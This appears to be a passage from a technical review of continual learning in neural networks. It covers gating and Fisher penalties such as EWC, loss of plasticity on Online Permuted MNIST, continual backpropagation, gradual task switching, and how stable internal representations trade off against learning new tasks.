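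| Second task | No remedy | Gating, g = 0.5 | Uniform penalty, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, partly new answers (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.81 | 0.25 / 0.56 |
| Half-changed format, same answers (a = 0.5, b = 1) | 0.75 / 0.94 | 0.44 / 0.96 | 0.44 / 0.90 |
| New format, same answers (a = 0, b = 1) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0.75 |

Gating helps a great deal when familiar inputs need partly new answers, because it weakens a response that is partly wrong. When only the format changes, this model forgets little or nothing. Gating then loses much of the transfer and improves retention only slightly, while the uniform penalty makes retention worse than using neither method.

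Transfer is highest when g = b/a, or g = 1 if b is larger than a. Retention improves as g shrinks, as long as enough inputs stay on to represent the task. If every combination of a and b between 0 and 1 is equally likely, g = 0.75 maximizes average transfer, raising it from 0.17 to 0.19, and raises average retention from 0.72 to 0.85.

A system can do better if it first checks how similar the new task is to the old one. In Hiratani's *adaptive gating*, the network tries the new task with the old gates before any training. The smaller the error, the more of the old gates it keeps. This gives a transfer of 0.68 for the half-changed format, compared with 0.44 for random gates. In a network with hidden layers, however, the check could be misleading after a full pixel shuffle. The error would be high because the network cannot read the new pixels yet, even if its core would be worth keeping.

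Two other mechanisms had no effect in the model. One let the weights from only some inputs change, and the other silenced weak inputs.

The *full* Fisher penalty did much better than any of these. In the linear model, it penalises changes in the outputs on old inputs, ‖(W − W_old)A₁‖², so the weights can change freely in any direction the old inputs do not use. Retention is then almost perfect at any penalty strength, and transfer is the same as without a penalty. The remaining loss is on the order of N_s/(N_x(1 − a²)), where N_s is the number of latent variables and N_x the number of inputs. With 10 latent variables and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.01 at a = 0.5 but 0.5 at a = 0.99, because almost no unused directions are left.

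EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which scores each weight separately and ignores how weights interact. Suppose a network learns the weights (0.5, 0.5) on task A, where the input (1, 1) should give 1. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 1. The weights (1, 0) solve both tasks, because task A depends only on the sum of the weights. A penalty that uses the full Fisher matrix lets the weights move there. The diagonal penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and with λ = 1 the weights stop at (0.75, 0.5), which gives 1.25 on task A and 0.75 on task B.

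Hiratani concluded that the diagonal version is much less robust to task similarity and to the strength of the penalty. In his digit network, a version of the full penalty that treats each layer separately kept retention high over a wide range of strengths and always beat the uniform penalty, but the diagonal version came much closer to this layer-by-layer version than the theory predicted. Hiratani attributes this to few hidden units being active at once, which leaves the scores for most weights close to zero. That would also help explain why EWC does well on permuted digits.

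### Eight hundred pixel orders

The opposite problem is *loss of plasticity*, a decline in the ability to learn new tasks, which can occur even when the old tasks no longer matter. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied it by training a network on up to 800 random pixel orders of MNIST in sequence, a test they call Online Permuted MNIST. The network had three hidden layers of 2,000 units and saw each of the 60,000 images once per pixel order, one at a time, with no signal when the pixel order changed. Its score for each pixel order was the share of images it classified correctly as they arrived, so faster learning meant a higher score.

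Scores rose over the first few pixel orders and then fell steadily. The decline appeared at several step sizes and when the order changed every 10,000, 100,000 or one million images. It was worst in small networks, but a network with 10,000 units per layer also lost some plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, the earlier version of this work, describes a similar test with pairs of ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network without hidden layers.

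Every pixel order is equally hard for a newly initialised fully connected network, so the decline must come from the network's earlier training. One would expect that training to help, since a network that already recognises digits needs only a new first layer for each new pixel order.

The early rise may be a sign of this kind of reuse or only a general benefit of earlier training. Dohare and colleagues think earlier knowledge cannot speed up learning much because successive pixel orders are largely independent. Yet their remedy scores higher than a network that restarts at every switch, which they attribute to earlier learning.

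Training longer on one format can make later formats harder to learn. Bonifazi, Chalas and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Understand Plasticity Through Neural Collapse?*, trained a network with 100 units per layer on a first pixel order for between 1 and 100 passes, then on later orders for one pass each. The longer they trained it on the first order, the worse it learned the later ones.

### What goes wrong inside the network

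Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied the decline.

- **Dead units.** A rectifier unit that outputs zero for every image gets no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. With a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 pixel orders. Pixel values are never negative, so a first-layer unit with strongly negative weights stays silent in any pixel order.
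- **Growing weights.** The average size of the weights kept increasing. Large weights can make the loss curve much more steeply in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent.
- **Falling effective rank.** This measures how many different directions a layer's activity really uses. If p_k is the share of the k-th singular value in the total, the effective rank is exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k). Four equal singular values give 4, whereas shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. A network with a low rank starts each new pixel order with few distinct features to build on.

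These changes do not fully explain the loss of plasticity, because networks with dropout lost more plasticity than plain networks despite scoring about the same on all three measures. The table shows how common training methods performed on Online Permuted MNIST.

| Method | Result over 800 pixel orders |
|---|---|
| Adam | severe decline, with about 60% of units dead |
| Dropout | worse than plain SGD |
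| Normalising each layer's activity | better than plain SGD at first, worse later |
| L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) | smaller decline, but more and more dead units |
| Shrink and Perturb (L2 plus small random noise) | almost no decline, if the noise is well tuned |

Dropout helped networks remember two pixel orders in the 2013 experiment and five in Mirzadeh and colleagues' study, but here it made them worse at learning new ones. A method can therefore do well on retention tests over a few formats and still do badly over hundreds.

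### Replacing a few units at a time

The only difference between the network at the start and later on is its weights, so Dohare and colleagues reasoned that the random starting weights must have useful properties that training destroys. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps adding small doses of fresh random weights. After each example, it updates a running score for how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer:

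u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. The algorithm then picks the tiny share of units with the lowest scores, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero so that they do not disturb the network's output. The new units also start with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects them from replacement for a set number of updates.

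With a replacement rate of one in a million, a layer of 2,000 units replaces one unit every 500 images, or 120 per pixel order. Over 800 pixel orders, performance did not decline at a wide range of replacement rates. The network had almost no dead units, its weights stopped growing, and its effective rank stayed high.

Later papers report similar successes. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) tries to make each layer roughly preserve the size of the signals passing through it, and it reports better results than competing methods on unseen permuted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. *SingularClip* reports minimal loss of plasticity on permuted MNIST and four other benchmarks. In the same comparison, a network that restarted at each switch also lost very little plasticity, as expected because the tasks are equally difficult.

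However, the causes are not settled. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (November 2026) traces part of the problem to the shape of activation functions such as the rectifier, which pushes the units' total inputs downwards during training. Two remedies based on this idea stopped the decline on pairs of ImageNet classes but only reduced it on permuted MNIST.

### Does the switch have to be sudden?

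Real formats often change gradually, as when a word acquires a new meaning while people still use the old one. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether sudden switches exaggerate the loss of plasticity. For pixel orders, they blended each image's old and new versions,

x = (1 − α)x_old + αx_new

and raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps. In another version, the training data contained a growing share of examples from the new task. Gradual change substantially reduced the loss of plasticity across four benchmarks. They suggest blending as a remedy even when the real change is sudden, although it requires access to data from both tasks during the transition.

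They argue that a sudden switch leaves the weights in a bad region of the new loss, while a gradual one lets them follow a moving minimum. They prove this for steps in which the new loss is the old one with its weights multiplied by a matrix W close to the identity. The minimum then moves from w* to W⁻¹w*, and gradient descent follows it. This shift resembles rewriting the first layer as W₁Pᵀ, which would keep every concept intact.

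The proof does not strictly cover blended pixel orders. If two pixels swap places, both take their average value at α = 0.5, so the difference between them is lost. Nearly every random shuffle contains such a swap or a longer loop of pixels with the same effect. The network therefore cannot follow one minimum from the old order to the new one, and part of the measured benefit must have another cause.

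### When stable codes prevent new learning

Si and Qin compared how much a network's internal representations change under different methods for preventing forgetting. They trained an 18-layer image network on 100 ImageNet classes, five at a time, and after each of the 20 tasks they recorded its representations of the same images from the first task.

| Method | Old tasks | Codes for the first task's images | New tasks |
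|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | quickly lost | changed | learned |
| EWC with a strong penalty | – | almost frozen | learned poorly |
| Learning without Forgetting | partly kept | changed gradually | learned |
| Rehearsal | best kept | changed steadily | learned |

Rehearsal preserved performance on old tasks but not the network's original representations of them. These representations moved further with each new task, especially in later layers, while the similarities between the representations of different images changed much less. In recurrent networks that learned 18 tasks, accuracy with rehearsal was at least 95% in almost every test, yet the correlation between the earliest and latest representations had fallen to 0.59.

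To test whether this movement matters, Si and Qin trained the network with rehearsal and added a penalty for moving the first task's codes in the last two of its four stages. As they strengthened the penalty, the codes moved less and accuracy on the first task stayed the same, but accuracy on new tasks fell. This is better evidence for the trade-off than their comparison between methods, because they did not match the methods for performance and chose an EWC penalty so strong that it served mainly as an example of freezing. However, the penalty on movement may hinder learning in other ways, and Si and Qin do not rule out a gentler way of holding the codes still.

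Their tasks introduced new classes rather than new formats. After a format change, a network could map new inputs to its existing codes, so keeping the core's codes fixed might do less harm. It could still do harm if the first layer has no spare units, because mapping new pixels to old codes would then change how the network processes the old pixels.

### What each method protects

The methods protect different parts of a network. The table lists what each one should preserve after a format change, based on how the method works and, where available, on the experiments above.

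| Method | Core | Ability to read the old format | Learning of further formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | important weights held | important weights held | harder with each format |
| Uniform penalty | all weights held | all weights held | poor |
| Activity gating | partly, if hidden units have gates | partly | good, with less reuse |
| Rehearsal | works as before, but codes can move | works as before | good |
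| Frozen core, with a new first layer for each format | fully | fully | good, but the network keeps growing |
| Continual backpropagation | units still in use stay | no protection | good |

The search by Li, Zhou and colleagues arrived at the frozen core for ten pixel orders. For 800 pixel orders and the network that Dohare and colleagues used, the frozen core would need 800 first layers with about 1.25 billion weights in total, compared with 8 million weights between the hidden layers.

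Learning without Forgetting is a poor fit for format changes because it trains the network to keep its old outputs on the new images. When the new images are shuffled digits, those outputs are mostly wrong. Both formats use the same ten labels, so the penalty for changing the outputs would work against learning the correct ones.

Continual backpropagation would tend to erase the old encoder. In the earlier example with four stroke detectors, the two units that read the old pixel order don't respond to any of the new images. Their scores shrink by 1% with each example, to about 37% of their original value after 100 images and 0.004% after 1,000, so they would be among the first units that the algorithm replaces. Units in the core that respond to both formats would keep high scores. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address forgetting, because the score reflects only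 current data. They suggest a longer-term score that also counts how useful a unit was in the past.
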